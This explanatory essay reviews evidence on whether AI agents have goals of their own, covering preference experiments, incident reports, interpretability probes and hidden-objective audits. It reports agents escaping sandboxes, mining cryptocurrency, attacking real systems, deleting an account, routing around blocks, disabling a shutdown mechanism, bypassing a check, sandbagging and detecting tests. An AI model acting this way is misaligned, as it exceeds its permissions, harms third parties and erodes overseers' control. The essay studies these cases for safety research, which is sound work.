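*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) tested whether three Claude models would keep choosing their favourite subjects when doing so became expensive.

The researchers first asked each model what it would like to discuss, using each of three prompts 100 times, and had another model extract keywords from the answers. When asked what they would most like to talk about or work on, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mentioned consciousness more than anything else, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 mostly mentioned AI. The answers depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt just invited Opus 4 to talk about anything it liked, it wrote mainly about liminal spaces (places of transition), and consciousness wasn't among its ten most frequent keywords.

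The researchers then built a virtual environment with a hallway and four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite subjects, and the others had coding problems, repetitive chores and harsh criticism of the model. Each session began with a tour in which the model read the first 25 words of every letter. It could then enter a room, read a letter, return to the hallway or wait. The rooms changed places at random between sessions.

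Each of the three models had ten free sessions, ten in which entering a room cost coins, and ten in which entering one earned coins, for 90 sessions in total. The prices and payments began after the model had read four letters. The model started the cost condition with 200 coins and the payment condition with none.

| Room | Price to enter | Payment for entering |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite subjects | 20 | 2 |
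| Coding problems | 10 | 10 |
| Repetitive chores | 10 | 10 |
| Criticism | 2 | 20 |

A model that chose letters at random would take 25% of them from its favourite room. The actual averages were as follows.

| Model | Free | With prices | With payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 26.0% | 27% | 19% |

In the free sessions, two of the models behaved in line with their stated preferences. Opus 4 exceeded 25% in nine of ten sessions, and Sonnet 4 in all ten. Sonnet 3.7 also stated preferences, but what it read barely reflected them.

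When prices were added, Opus 4 again exceeded 25% in nine sessions out of ten, while Sonnet 4 fell to about chance. Sonnet 4 also got stuck in loops and misread which actions were available, so confusion may partly explain its drop.

The models' choices differed most clearly from their stated preferences when payments were involved. Sonnet 4 read an average of 4.6 critical letters and 2.5 letters on its favourite subjects, and about half of the letters Sonnet 3.7 read were critical. Opus 4's average stayed above 25%, but its sessions ranged from 7% to 58%, and four of the ten fell below 25%. With results this varied, ten sessions are not enough to rule out chance.

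Tagliabue and Dung argue that 25% is too strict a standard when the favourite room costs ten times as much as the cheapest. Shoppers typically buy about 10% less of something when its price rises by 10%, so a model that stays at 25% despite such a price difference must like the letters a lot. This would be a good argument if the coins had been worth something, but they were worth nothing.

### Did the models pay at all?

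The researchers never told the models what the coins were for, and they acknowledge giving the models no reason to save or spend them. In 26 of the 28 cost sessions with a recorded final balance, the model finished with more than 100 of its 200 coins. A model may therefore have spent coins on an expensive option without strongly preferring it.

The percentages also include the four letters that the model read before the prices began, and a single payment let it read every letter in a room. Opus 4 ended one session with 198 coins, having spent only two, the price of one visit to the room of criticism, so it can't have paid to enter its favourite room. Yet 36% of the letters it read in that session came from its favourite room, which makes it look as though the model still preferred that room once it had to pay.

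The same problem affects the average. Opus 4 read 166 letters in its cost sessions, 40 of them before prices applied. If it chose those 40 as it did in the free sessions, about 34% of the remaining letters came from its favourite room. If it took as many of those 40 as possible from that room, the figure drops to 17%. The session logs are public, so anyone could count the paid visits directly.

Models were paid coins for entering a room, and they discovered that they could go in and out without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes this way. The coins were worthless, but models get a lot of training on tasks with scores and may have learned to raise any number that looks like one. If so, the payment sessions are better evidence of that habit than of how weakly the models preferred their favourite letters.

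In one session, Opus 4 instead stopped in the hallway and wrote that it needed to "resist the temptation" to accumulate coins. Character training could produce this language, which sounds like someone defending their values against a bribe, and so could novels in which people refuse bribes. In another session, Opus 4 went in and out of the room of criticism for coins and described this as being "present for failure".

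Tagliabue and Dung reply that if the experiment had been only about coins, all three models should have maximised them in the same way. The models did differ, but this might reflect how strongly each one responds to a counter, or how it talks about money, rather than how much it values the letters.

Three changes would make the test much stronger. Researchers could apply the penalty to each letter instead of each visit, and take away something the model demonstrably works for, such as the tool calls it needs to finish an assigned task. They could also give each model the letters written for another model's favourite subjects. If Opus 4 liked those just as much, that would mean it prefers open-ended letters to chores and insults, whatever the letters' subject.

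Another experiment in the same study suggests that self-reports are weak evidence by themselves. The researchers gave the models a wellbeing questionnaire scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4's average rose from 178 to 204 when the prompt also asked it to put its answer in a code block, an instruction unrelated to wellbeing.

### Paying for information that can't help

Even if the model had to give up something more suitable, its choice to read letters would be hard to interpret, because it might expect reading them to be useful. Research on animals and people offers a clearer test, in which the subject can give something up for information that can't change any outcome.

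Suppose an agent must choose between two boxes, each with a 50% chance of containing ten coins. Choosing the first box costs one coin, and a lamp then shows immediately whether the box is full. Choosing the second is free, but its lamp lights up at random. Either box opens after a minute, and the agent can't affect the result after choosing. The first box is worth four coins on average after the fee and the second is worth five, so an agent that wants only coins should always take the second.

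In experiments of this type, pigeons, monkeys and people have all given up some food, water or money for advance news about a reward. Curiosity doesn't always explain this, because a lamp that signals a reward may become attractive in itself. Researchers can check by making the news mostly bad. An animal that just enjoys the good signal should lose interest, while one that wants to know should still give up food or water for the news.

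None of the language-model studies above offered this choice. The potion game comes closest, since the recipes had no assigned use, but models gave up only some successful attempts to learn them. There is also some reason to doubt that many models would give something up to explore. When Everitt and colleagues had models build towers from blocks, the models often took too few measurements, even though measuring would have improved the result.

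An experiment could give a language model a puzzle and 20 tool calls to solve it. At some point, the model could use one of these calls to learn the solution to an unrelated puzzle that it will never see again. Several explanations would predict that the model sometimes does this, but they differ on what should make it stop.

| Why the model might pay | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
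| It expects the information to help | Give it many rounds in which the information never helps | It stops paying |
| The prompt encouraged exploration | Remove the encouragement | It stops paying |
| It imitates curious characters in human writing | Replace the story with neutral codes | It pays less |
| The tool calls are worth nothing to it | Leave too few calls to waste one | It stops paying |
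| It has a learned goal of finding out | Make all these changes and block the usual way to ask | It still pays up to some price and finds another way |

The test needs one more check. The model should pay more for information that does help, because otherwise it may not understand the choice.

### Models that suspect a test

All these experiments are recognizable as experiments, and a model placed in a hallway with four rooms and a purse of coins has good reason to suspect that it is being observed. In pilot sessions, Opus 4 often suggested that the setting was a test of its reasoning, psychology or ethics. It no longer did so in the main sessions. Tagliabue and Dung attribute this to a change in the tone of the critical letters, but Opus 4 may still have suspected a test without mentioning it.

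Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge research showing that leading models can sometimes detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. They reply that nobody told the models in their study what to prefer, so the models had no obvious answer to aim for. That reduces the concern, but a model can still guess what the researchers would like to see.

If a model suspects it is being tested, that could bias the results in either direction. It may choose philosophy over coins because it thinks its examiners admire depth, which would make a trained performance look like a preference it will give up coins for. It may also hide a preference it would otherwise act on, if it thinks they are checking for unauthorised goals. Comparing sessions in which the model mentions suspicion with those in which it doesn't would help only if it always wrote its suspicions down.

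A better approach is to hide the choice in ordinary work. Researchers could give a model a long programming job in which some files contain material on its supposed favourite subject, and reading them takes time the job needs. If the model reads them anyway, and more often than equally complex files on another subject, it is less likely to be performing for an audience.

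## What do reported cases of agents acting outside their task show?

Developers sometimes discover that an agent did something during training or testing that nobody had asked for. These incidents weren't designed to reveal a preference, so the agent had less reason to guess which preference an experimenter hoped to see. They also weren't designed to separate rival explanations, so what we can learn from them depends on what the developers recorded and what they tested afterwards.

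### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

ROME is a coding agent from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers' paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), says that Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations early one morning. The traffic came from the developers' own training servers and included signs of cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal systems. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations recurred in different runs, with no clear pattern over time.

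The team compared the times of the alerts with its logs and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. In the most striking case, it opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. It also mined cryptocurrency on processors that the team needed for training.

Mining was not part of the tasks or needed to complete them. The developers call these acts "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase is confusing because a side effect is normally not instrumental to anything.

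It is hard to say what goal the mining could have served. The developers rule out the assigned task. The training reward is also an unlikely explanation, since ROME's programming tasks came with automatic tests, and coins don't help code pass a test. If the agent was mining to fund some other goal, we would expect it to keep the coins somewhere and try to spend them, but the developers mention no purchase and no reasoning about money.

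Other people have suggested motives for the agent to fill this gap. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), the agent "went rogue and started a side hustle". Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presents the mining as a way to get a high reward. In the LessWrong discussion *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, one person wrote that the agent had concluded that money would help it complete its task, and another asked where the paper mentioned this.

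Imitation and accident are at least as plausible as a goal in explaining ROME's mining. ROME trained on about a million software repositories, command-line sessions from developer forums, and recordings of stronger models. Some of this material may well have shown people setting up mining software. The developers then trained ROME with a variant of REINFORCE, so the mining could also be a by-product of training, like the harmless detour to the lamp. The mining took computing power away from training, but it did not necessarily lower the agent's score in any episode.

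Nobody outside the development team can tell what the mining was for, or whether it had a purpose, because the data that could settle this are missing. The developers analysed their logs statistically, but their account of the incident includes no counts, transcripts or rewards, and doesn't identify the version of the model involved. In it, they first describe collecting example runs with several language models, then attribute the mining to reinforcement learning. To support that, they would need to show that the same model mined less often before reinforcement learning.

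### Mythos Preview's unrequested posts

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model did both. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several hard-to-find but public websites.

Anthropic interprets the posts as an effort to demonstrate success. It is fairly confident that in this and similar incidents the model was trying to do a user's task by unwanted means rather than pursue a hidden goal. Some of its evidence comes from an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. When it succeeded, it always used the access only to complete its task.

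This is good evidence against a general goal of getting onto the internet. It is weaker evidence about the posts, because the model made them after it had sent the message. The description of the incident doesn't include the model's reasoning about the posts or a rerun with different instructions, so "demonstrating success" remains a reasonable guess.

Carelessness about where to share things could also explain the posts after the test. In internal use, Mythos Preview very occasionally put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, apparently just to show it to the user's colleagues. An early version also published internal work against the user's wishes.

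Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by repeating the test with a few changes. If the model is trying to prove its success to the researcher, it should stop posting when the prompt says the researcher will receive automatic confirmation. If it is careless about where it shares things, it should put many of its posts on a private page when one is just as easy to use. If it has a goal of publicising its methods, it should keep posting publicly despite both changes, look for another site when the first is blocked, and publish its methods after unrelated tasks too.

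### Claude models in misconfigured security tests

The incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) are much better documented. Four Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises in which they had to find secret information on a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

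- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used login details from one of them to enter a company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It broke into neighbouring systems, and stopped when it recognised a real company.
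- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to abort the task, and broke into other machines when the abort command didn't work.

In July, Anthropic said that the models in the first three incidents seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The other fault it found was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

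At one point, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency. From outside, this would have resembled ROME's mining, but here the transcript shows that the model wanted the money to pay for a phone number. It needed the number to get an email account, and the account to publish the package that was supposed to get it the secret.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcripts with something changed, which is the kind of test missing from the ROME case.

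| Model | Change | Result in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger hints that the systems were real | Carried on about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that a system was real | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems it could touch | Stopped at once in 90% if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
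| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Engaged with the system in about 23%, down from 69% |
| Research model | Permission to give up if its environment had failed | Gave up in all of them within four turns of losing its target |

The research model's behaviour is the best evidence against exploration for its own sake. It left when it was allowed to, and a model that wanted to look around the network or liked breaking into things would have had no reason to leave. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times. Both models seem to have pursued an assigned goal too far because they had no accepted way to stop.

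This evidence has limits. The permission to quit was part of the instructions, which models learn to follow, and Mythos 5 might have responded differently. When the research model received the same permission later, after it had begun to raise the possibility that its surroundings weren't real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of replays. The replays also began with a history of the model's earlier actions, which may have encouraged it to continue. The effect of the reminders suggests that this history matters, since three turns of Mythos 5's own activity considerably weakened an instruction.

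We know fairly well what these models were trying to do. But Anthropic couldn't trace their biased reasoning to a single root cause in training, so we don't know why they were so bad at noticing that they should stop.

### The five explanations applied

| Explanation | ROME's mining | Mythos Preview's posts | Claude models in security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden usefulness for reward | Unlikely, but the rewards are unpublished | Possible if graders favoured visible proof of success | Likely to play a part, if training rewarded persistence on similar tasks |
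| Training by-product | Plausible | Plausible, as a careless habit of sharing | Plausible for the biased reasoning |
| Imitation | Plausible, given the training data | Plausible, since hackers often publish their methods | Plausible in part, since the prompt set up a hacking exercise |
| Random noise | Can't explain the many steps involved, but may explain why only some runs included mining | Can't explain several similar posts, but may explain why they happened in this run | Poor: four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company |
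| Learned goal | Possible but untested | Possible, though Anthropic doubts it | Strong pursuit of the assigned goal, with no sign of another |

Only the security tests include enough experiments to change our initial views much. Most of the entries for ROME are guesses based on how its developers trained it.

### Why alarming incidents are weak evidence of new goals

People hear about incidents because they are alarming. Suppose no agent has any goal of its own, but one run in 100,000 goes alarmingly wrong by accident. Over a million independent runs, the probability of at least one such incident is

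$$1-(1-0.00001)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.99995.$$

An incident somewhere would be hardly more likely if some agents had goals of their own than if none did. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, so a report that an agent did something alarming is, by itself, almost no evidence about goals. The details of the incident may still be informative.

The way incidents are detected adds another bias. A firewall can flag cryptocurrency mining, but not an agent that spends an hour reading irrelevant files. If ROME had also tinkered harmlessly in thousands of episodes, the alerts wouldn't have shown it. Known incidents therefore over-represent attempts to make money or break into systems, which makes agents look as if they have the goals that people already fear.

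Repeated reports of one incident can make it look like several. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), with an AI-generated summary. The stated reason for including the case refers to an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot. Such an entry adds no independent evidence to the developers' original account.

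Selection can also favour innocent explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such incidents, describes ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations. For example, while solving mathematics problems, some models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, but stopped doing so when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. The essay argues convincingly that a bad act alone doesn't reveal a motive. But the cases were chosen because they had benign explanations, so they don't show how common such explanations are.

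METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To judge how strong a tendency this reflects, we would also need to know how many times agents had the opportunity to act this way.

In Anthropic's figures, the rate of harmful actions depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found only the four known incidents, which comprised seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. But in its simulations of similar security exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate in the transcripts is so low partly because most of them presumably gave the model no comparable opportunity. The rate in the simulations may be too high, because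 an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Mythos 5 often correctly concluded that its surroundings were simulated.

Controlled changes are the best remedy, and they can reveal a motive as well as rule one out. In another case from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to some software. Existing errors blocked its work, and in 13% of runs it bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when the researchers reduced the number of errors. When they asked it about the situation in the third person, it never advised leaving the errors alone. Both results fit a reluctance to do tedious work better than a misunderstanding. The researchers could test this because the behaviour, though undramatic, was common enough to measure.

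### Rare acts can still matter

One reply is that the cause hardly matters for safety. Opus 4.7 deleted a real account, and the harm would have been the same whether the model acted out of a goal, a habit or confusion. Even rare behavior can be a problem at scale. If an agent tries to get around restrictions in 1 of every 10,000 responses, a company that generates 10 million responses a day will have 1,000 attempts a day.

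More capable models can also do more damage when they fail. Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire experts for harder climbs. Anthropic considered the model its best aligned so far but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

This reply is right that ROME's internet access should be cut off without waiting for a theory of its motives, but the cause of its behavior matters for what to do next. If an agent deletes a monitoring program because it is confused, requiring approval for deletions may be enough, but an agent that is trying to avoid monitoring will look for a way around that rule.

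Anthropic saw some of this difference when it tested how models respond to a system that blocks dangerous actions. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route. Mythos 5 was pursuing its goal flexibly, although the goal came from the prompt. A single block is therefore a less reliable safeguard for Mythos 5 than for Opus 4.7.

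### What a useful incident report would record

Public reports usually leave out the information needed to identify a cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that developers contribute to current incident databases voluntarily, so these rarely include sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. They ask for activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about its tools.

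One example shows why even the developer's hidden instructions matter. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced the behaviour to a change in Grok's instructions, but a user who couldn't see them might have thought the model had acquired an obsession.

To help distinguish the five explanations, a report should include:

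- the exact version of the model, the full prompt and any hidden instructions;
- a complete log of actions, tool outputs and written reasoning, starting well before the incident;
- what the agent could access, which limits it knew about, and whether it had a way to stop;
- the training reward in episodes with and without the behaviour, and how often the behaviour occurred at each stage of training;
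- the number of runs in which the agent had a similar opportunity, and how investigators searched them;
- what the agent did after it finished the task, and after someone blocked it;
- the results of reruns that change one thing at a time, including those in which the behaviour disappeared;
- a saved copy of the files and software, so that others can repeat the reruns.

Even a full record may not allow an exact replay if the agent used live websites, which change. Investigators can have another model simulate the websites' responses, but the agent may then notice that something is artificial.

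Outsiders also need enough access to check the developer's interpretation. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to investigate the security-test incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR had much less material for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing.

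## Can looking inside a network confirm a goal that behaviour suggests?

An investigator with access to the model, not just its logs, can also examine what happens inside the network while it acts. As the network processes an input, its units produce numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, these change with every input, and researchers can record or overwrite them while the network runs.

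Looking inside the network could help when two explanations predict the same actions and therefore get the same score on behavioural measures such as MEG. If an agent visits a lamp because that is its goal, we might expect the network to represent the lamp as a destination before the agent sets off. We might also expect that representation to be linked to whether the agent goes, and altering it to change the agent's course. Failing to find these things would be weaker evidence against the goal than finding them would be for it, since a learned goal needn't have a tidy representation.

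### Reading a representation and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact, such as the lamp's position, from a network's activations. If it predicts accurately on new mazes, the activations contain that information. But a network that receives a picture of the whole maze may encode the position of everything in it, including things that never affect its choices. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself, so researchers compare it with a probe that receives only the original input.

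An intervention changes a network's activations while keeping the input the same. If the agent then acts differently, those activations must affect its behaviour, which a probe can't show. But almost any large edit can disrupt a network, so researchers also need to test irrelevant edits of the same size.

The simplest interventions reuse a probe. A linear probe scores each possibility $k$ by multiplying the activations $g$ by a list of learned weights $w_k$ and adding up the results, written $w_k \cdot g$. Adding $w_k$ to the activations gives

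$$w_k \cdot (g + w_k) = w_k \cdot g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2,$$

so the probe's score for $k$ is bound to rise. A probe that now reads "lamp on the left" therefore proves nothing. What matters is whether the agent turns left.

### The cheese signal

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese in the top right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance from the fork was short, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. Only walking distance affects how long the trip takes, so this looks more like a reaction to nearby cheese than a judgement about the length of the trip.

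The network has 128 grids of activations about halfway through, which roughly match the layout of the maze. The researchers looked through them by eye and found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these 11 grids with ones from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the fork. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place, so the grids affect the agent mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position.

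Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often made the agent walk to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese, but the control was only partial. In small mazes without cheese, the agent's typical probability of taking each step along the direct path to the chosen square averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one activation and 0.695 when they edited all 11 grids. At 0.647 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong turn only about 1% of the time, although it could recover from mistakes. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than any edit, so the network probably tracks cheese in other ways too.

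The cheese signal clearly steers the agent, but a signal for where the cheese is differs from a goal of reaching it. Editing the signal may amount to showing the agent an imaginary piece of cheese. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the signal often had the same effect as the network not seeing the cheese, and that adding more of it didn't make the agent pursue the cheese more strongly.

The unintended goal, reaching the corner, was harder to confirm. Adding a "top-right" pattern to the activations made the agent more likely to head there, but subtracting the pattern didn't make it less likely. The pattern may therefore not be what normally takes the agent to the corner.

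### Plans in a box-pushing game

A representation of what an agent is about to do would be better evidence of a goal than a representation of what it sees. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for one in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a bad push can make the level unsolvable. The agent's designers did not give it a separate model for predicting the results of its moves.

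The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, and their combined predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the agent had walked them. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, as we would expect if it was using the time to plan.

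They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To redirect the agent, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Part of the network edited | Agent walks the long way: probe's pattern | Random pattern | Agent pushes a box the long way: probe's pattern | Random pattern |
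|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

A control is necessary because random patterns of the same size as the real ones sent the agent the long way round in about 30% of levels on average. Results varied enormously from one random pattern to the next. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it.

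This is strong evidence that the agent acts on internal plans. The "never" edit also resembles a wall across the usual path, although it changes only the activations, and the agent still got its boxes onto the targets. But the edit also pointed the agent towards the alternative, so it isn't a pure test of flexibility. And because training rewarded the agent for solving puzzles, the experiment didn't reveal a goal that anyone had doubted.

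### A readable map that edits barely touch

Arghal and colleagues tried something similar on the language model that picked up useless keys. Their probes recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's activations, and the average error in the target's position was less than two squares, even on 15-by-15 grids. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe classified only 39.1% of squares correctly, while a more powerful probe classified 75.7% correctly.

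The decoded map may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model often misjudged where things were rather than abandoning the target. But a map with the target slightly out of place will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Repeating the measurement with randomly shifted maps would show how many.

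The researchers then replaced activations with ones from a maze in which the model or its target was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the maze or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map didn't change the choices. So probes can read a map from the model's activations, but this experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the map to choose where to go.

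### Audits with a known answer

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. Hidden-objective audits test whether people can find a goal without being told what it is. One group trains a goal or habit into a language model, often also training the model to deny it, and another group tries to discover it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 audit in which four teams examined a model with a hidden aim of exploiting its graders, and three teams found the aim. People can do such an audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic also built AI auditors. According to Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single AI auditor succeeded at the same audit 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many raised this to 42%. Tools for looking inside the model and for searching its training data were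 key to success. However, Anthropic had developed the auditors on this same audit, so they might do worse on others.

Sheshadri and colleagues then tested such tools more widely, on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI auditor that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, and the best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a helper model wrote many openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. This could bring out information that the target did not disclose in chat.

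Tools that read or changed a model's activations helped less. They raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the same tools made the auditor slightly worse. One intervention, meant to make models more honest, lowered overall success to 22.3% because models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditor followed these false leads.

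We also can't learn much about false alarms from the success rates. The auditor in AuditBench could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, so it wasn't penalised for wrong guesses. Measuring false alarms requires audits that include clean models.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran an auditing game in which some models hid their abilities and the innocent ones had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, the auditors had accused all three innocent models and missed one of the two guilty ones. Probes for deception picked out a guilty model, but they also responded to the odd habits.

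In a later audit at Anthropic, a human auditor did much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that he correctly identified three saboteurs and two clean models within two hours. The saboteurs had not been trained to cover their tracks, yet the automated auditor's overall reports and scores exposed only one of them. It had flagged incriminating conversations for the other two, but these were lost among thousands of others, and the human found them by reading the most suspicious conversations himself.

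### Are planted goals a fair test?

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that nobody planned. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training tends to change a small, recognisable part of a network, whereas an unplanned goal may be spread more widely. Auditors looking for a planted goal also know that there is something to find. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted aims such as promoting an invented dessert brand, then ranked internal features by how much they differed between prompts that triggered the aim and prompts that didn't. The top feature matched the planted aim in all six runs. But someone investigating an unexplained habit wouldn't know in advance which prompts trigger it.

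In other ways, planted goals may be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers often train models with planted goals to conceal what they are doing, whereas nobody trained ChatGPT to hide its references to goblins. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform has no reasoning about it to discover, whereas a model that worked out the same strategy for itself might write it down. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that works on planted behaviours will also work on natural ones. The AuditBench results also suggest caution, since success depended heavily on which of two kinds of training the researchers used to plant the behaviour.

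A planted behaviour may also not be a goal. A model trained to flatter users might flatter in response to certain prompts without pursuing any outcome. An auditor who discovered the flattery would have succeeded, but would still need to test the model with obstacles and changed circumstances to find out whether it was pursuing one.

### Does written reasoning reveal a motive?

Asking a model about its motives is the easiest way to look for them, but the answers are unreliable. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) put 22 questions to the language model Llama 3.3 70B and to a version trained to exploit its graders' biases. Both models said yes when asked whether they had a "hidden objective" and no when asked about a "secret objective", so neither answer distinguishes the bias-exploiting version from the original.

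The reasoning a model writes before it answers may reveal more than probes do. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief or habit and deny it when asked. One model treated every user as female while claiming not to know the user's gender. They scored each method of detecting the lies by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing would score 0.5. A second language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82. The best probe scored 0.65, and two older methods scored 0.52 and 0.50.

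As Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison favours the reader of the reasoning, because they had trained the models to write their hidden beliefs there. A score of 0.82 is less impressive when lies are rare. Suppose one answer in 100 is a lie, and a detector flags 82% of lies and 18% of honest answers. Among 10,000 answers, it will flag 82 lies and 1,782 honest answers, so fewer than one flagged answer in 20 is a lie.

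Training can also make reasoning less informative by accident. If developers want a model to take fewer shortcuts but mistakenly penalise it for mentioning them in its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving them out while taking as many as before. Anyone who counted only the mentions would then think its behaviour had improved. An absence of suspicious reasoning is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour unless we know that training never penalised such reasoning. A model may also tailor its written reasoning to evaluators when it detects signs of a test.

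Reasoning that does state a motive needs the same check as a probe. Suppose a model writes that it will fetch a key because keys are usually useful, then fetches it. Researchers could delete that sentence, let the model continue, and see whether it still fetches the key. They should also try inserting an equally good reason to fetch a bucket. If the model then fetches the bucket, it may act on almost any reason written there, so the effect of the original sentence is weak evidence of a lasting interest in keys.

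### A combined test for an unrewarded habit

The useless key would suit a test that combines behavioural and internal evidence. Researchers would first put the key in new places and behind walls to see whether the model pursues it flexibly. They would then train one probe to read where the key is and another to read whether the model is going to fetch it. The second probe is needed because, as with the cheese, a signal for the key's position might reflect only what the model sees. Before each run, the second probe should predict more accurately than the maze's layout does whether the model will fetch the key.

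The final step is to edit both signals in mazes that the researchers didn't use to train the probes. The explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Move the signal for the key's position | Also put a wall in the way | Remove the signal for fetching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of taking a fixed route | Same route as before | Gets stuck if the wall blocks that route | Same route as before |
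| Reflex to step towards keys | Heads for the new place | Gets stuck | Still steps towards the key |
| Learned goal of getting the key | Heads for the new place | Goes round | Ignores the key but still reaches the target |

Random edits of the same size, and edits to the signal for an equally visible object, would show whether the effect is specific to the key. If edits in a single layer have no effect, as in Arghal and colleagues' experiment, the test is inconclusive, because the network may hold the information in several places. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the key is the model's final goal or a means of opening a door.

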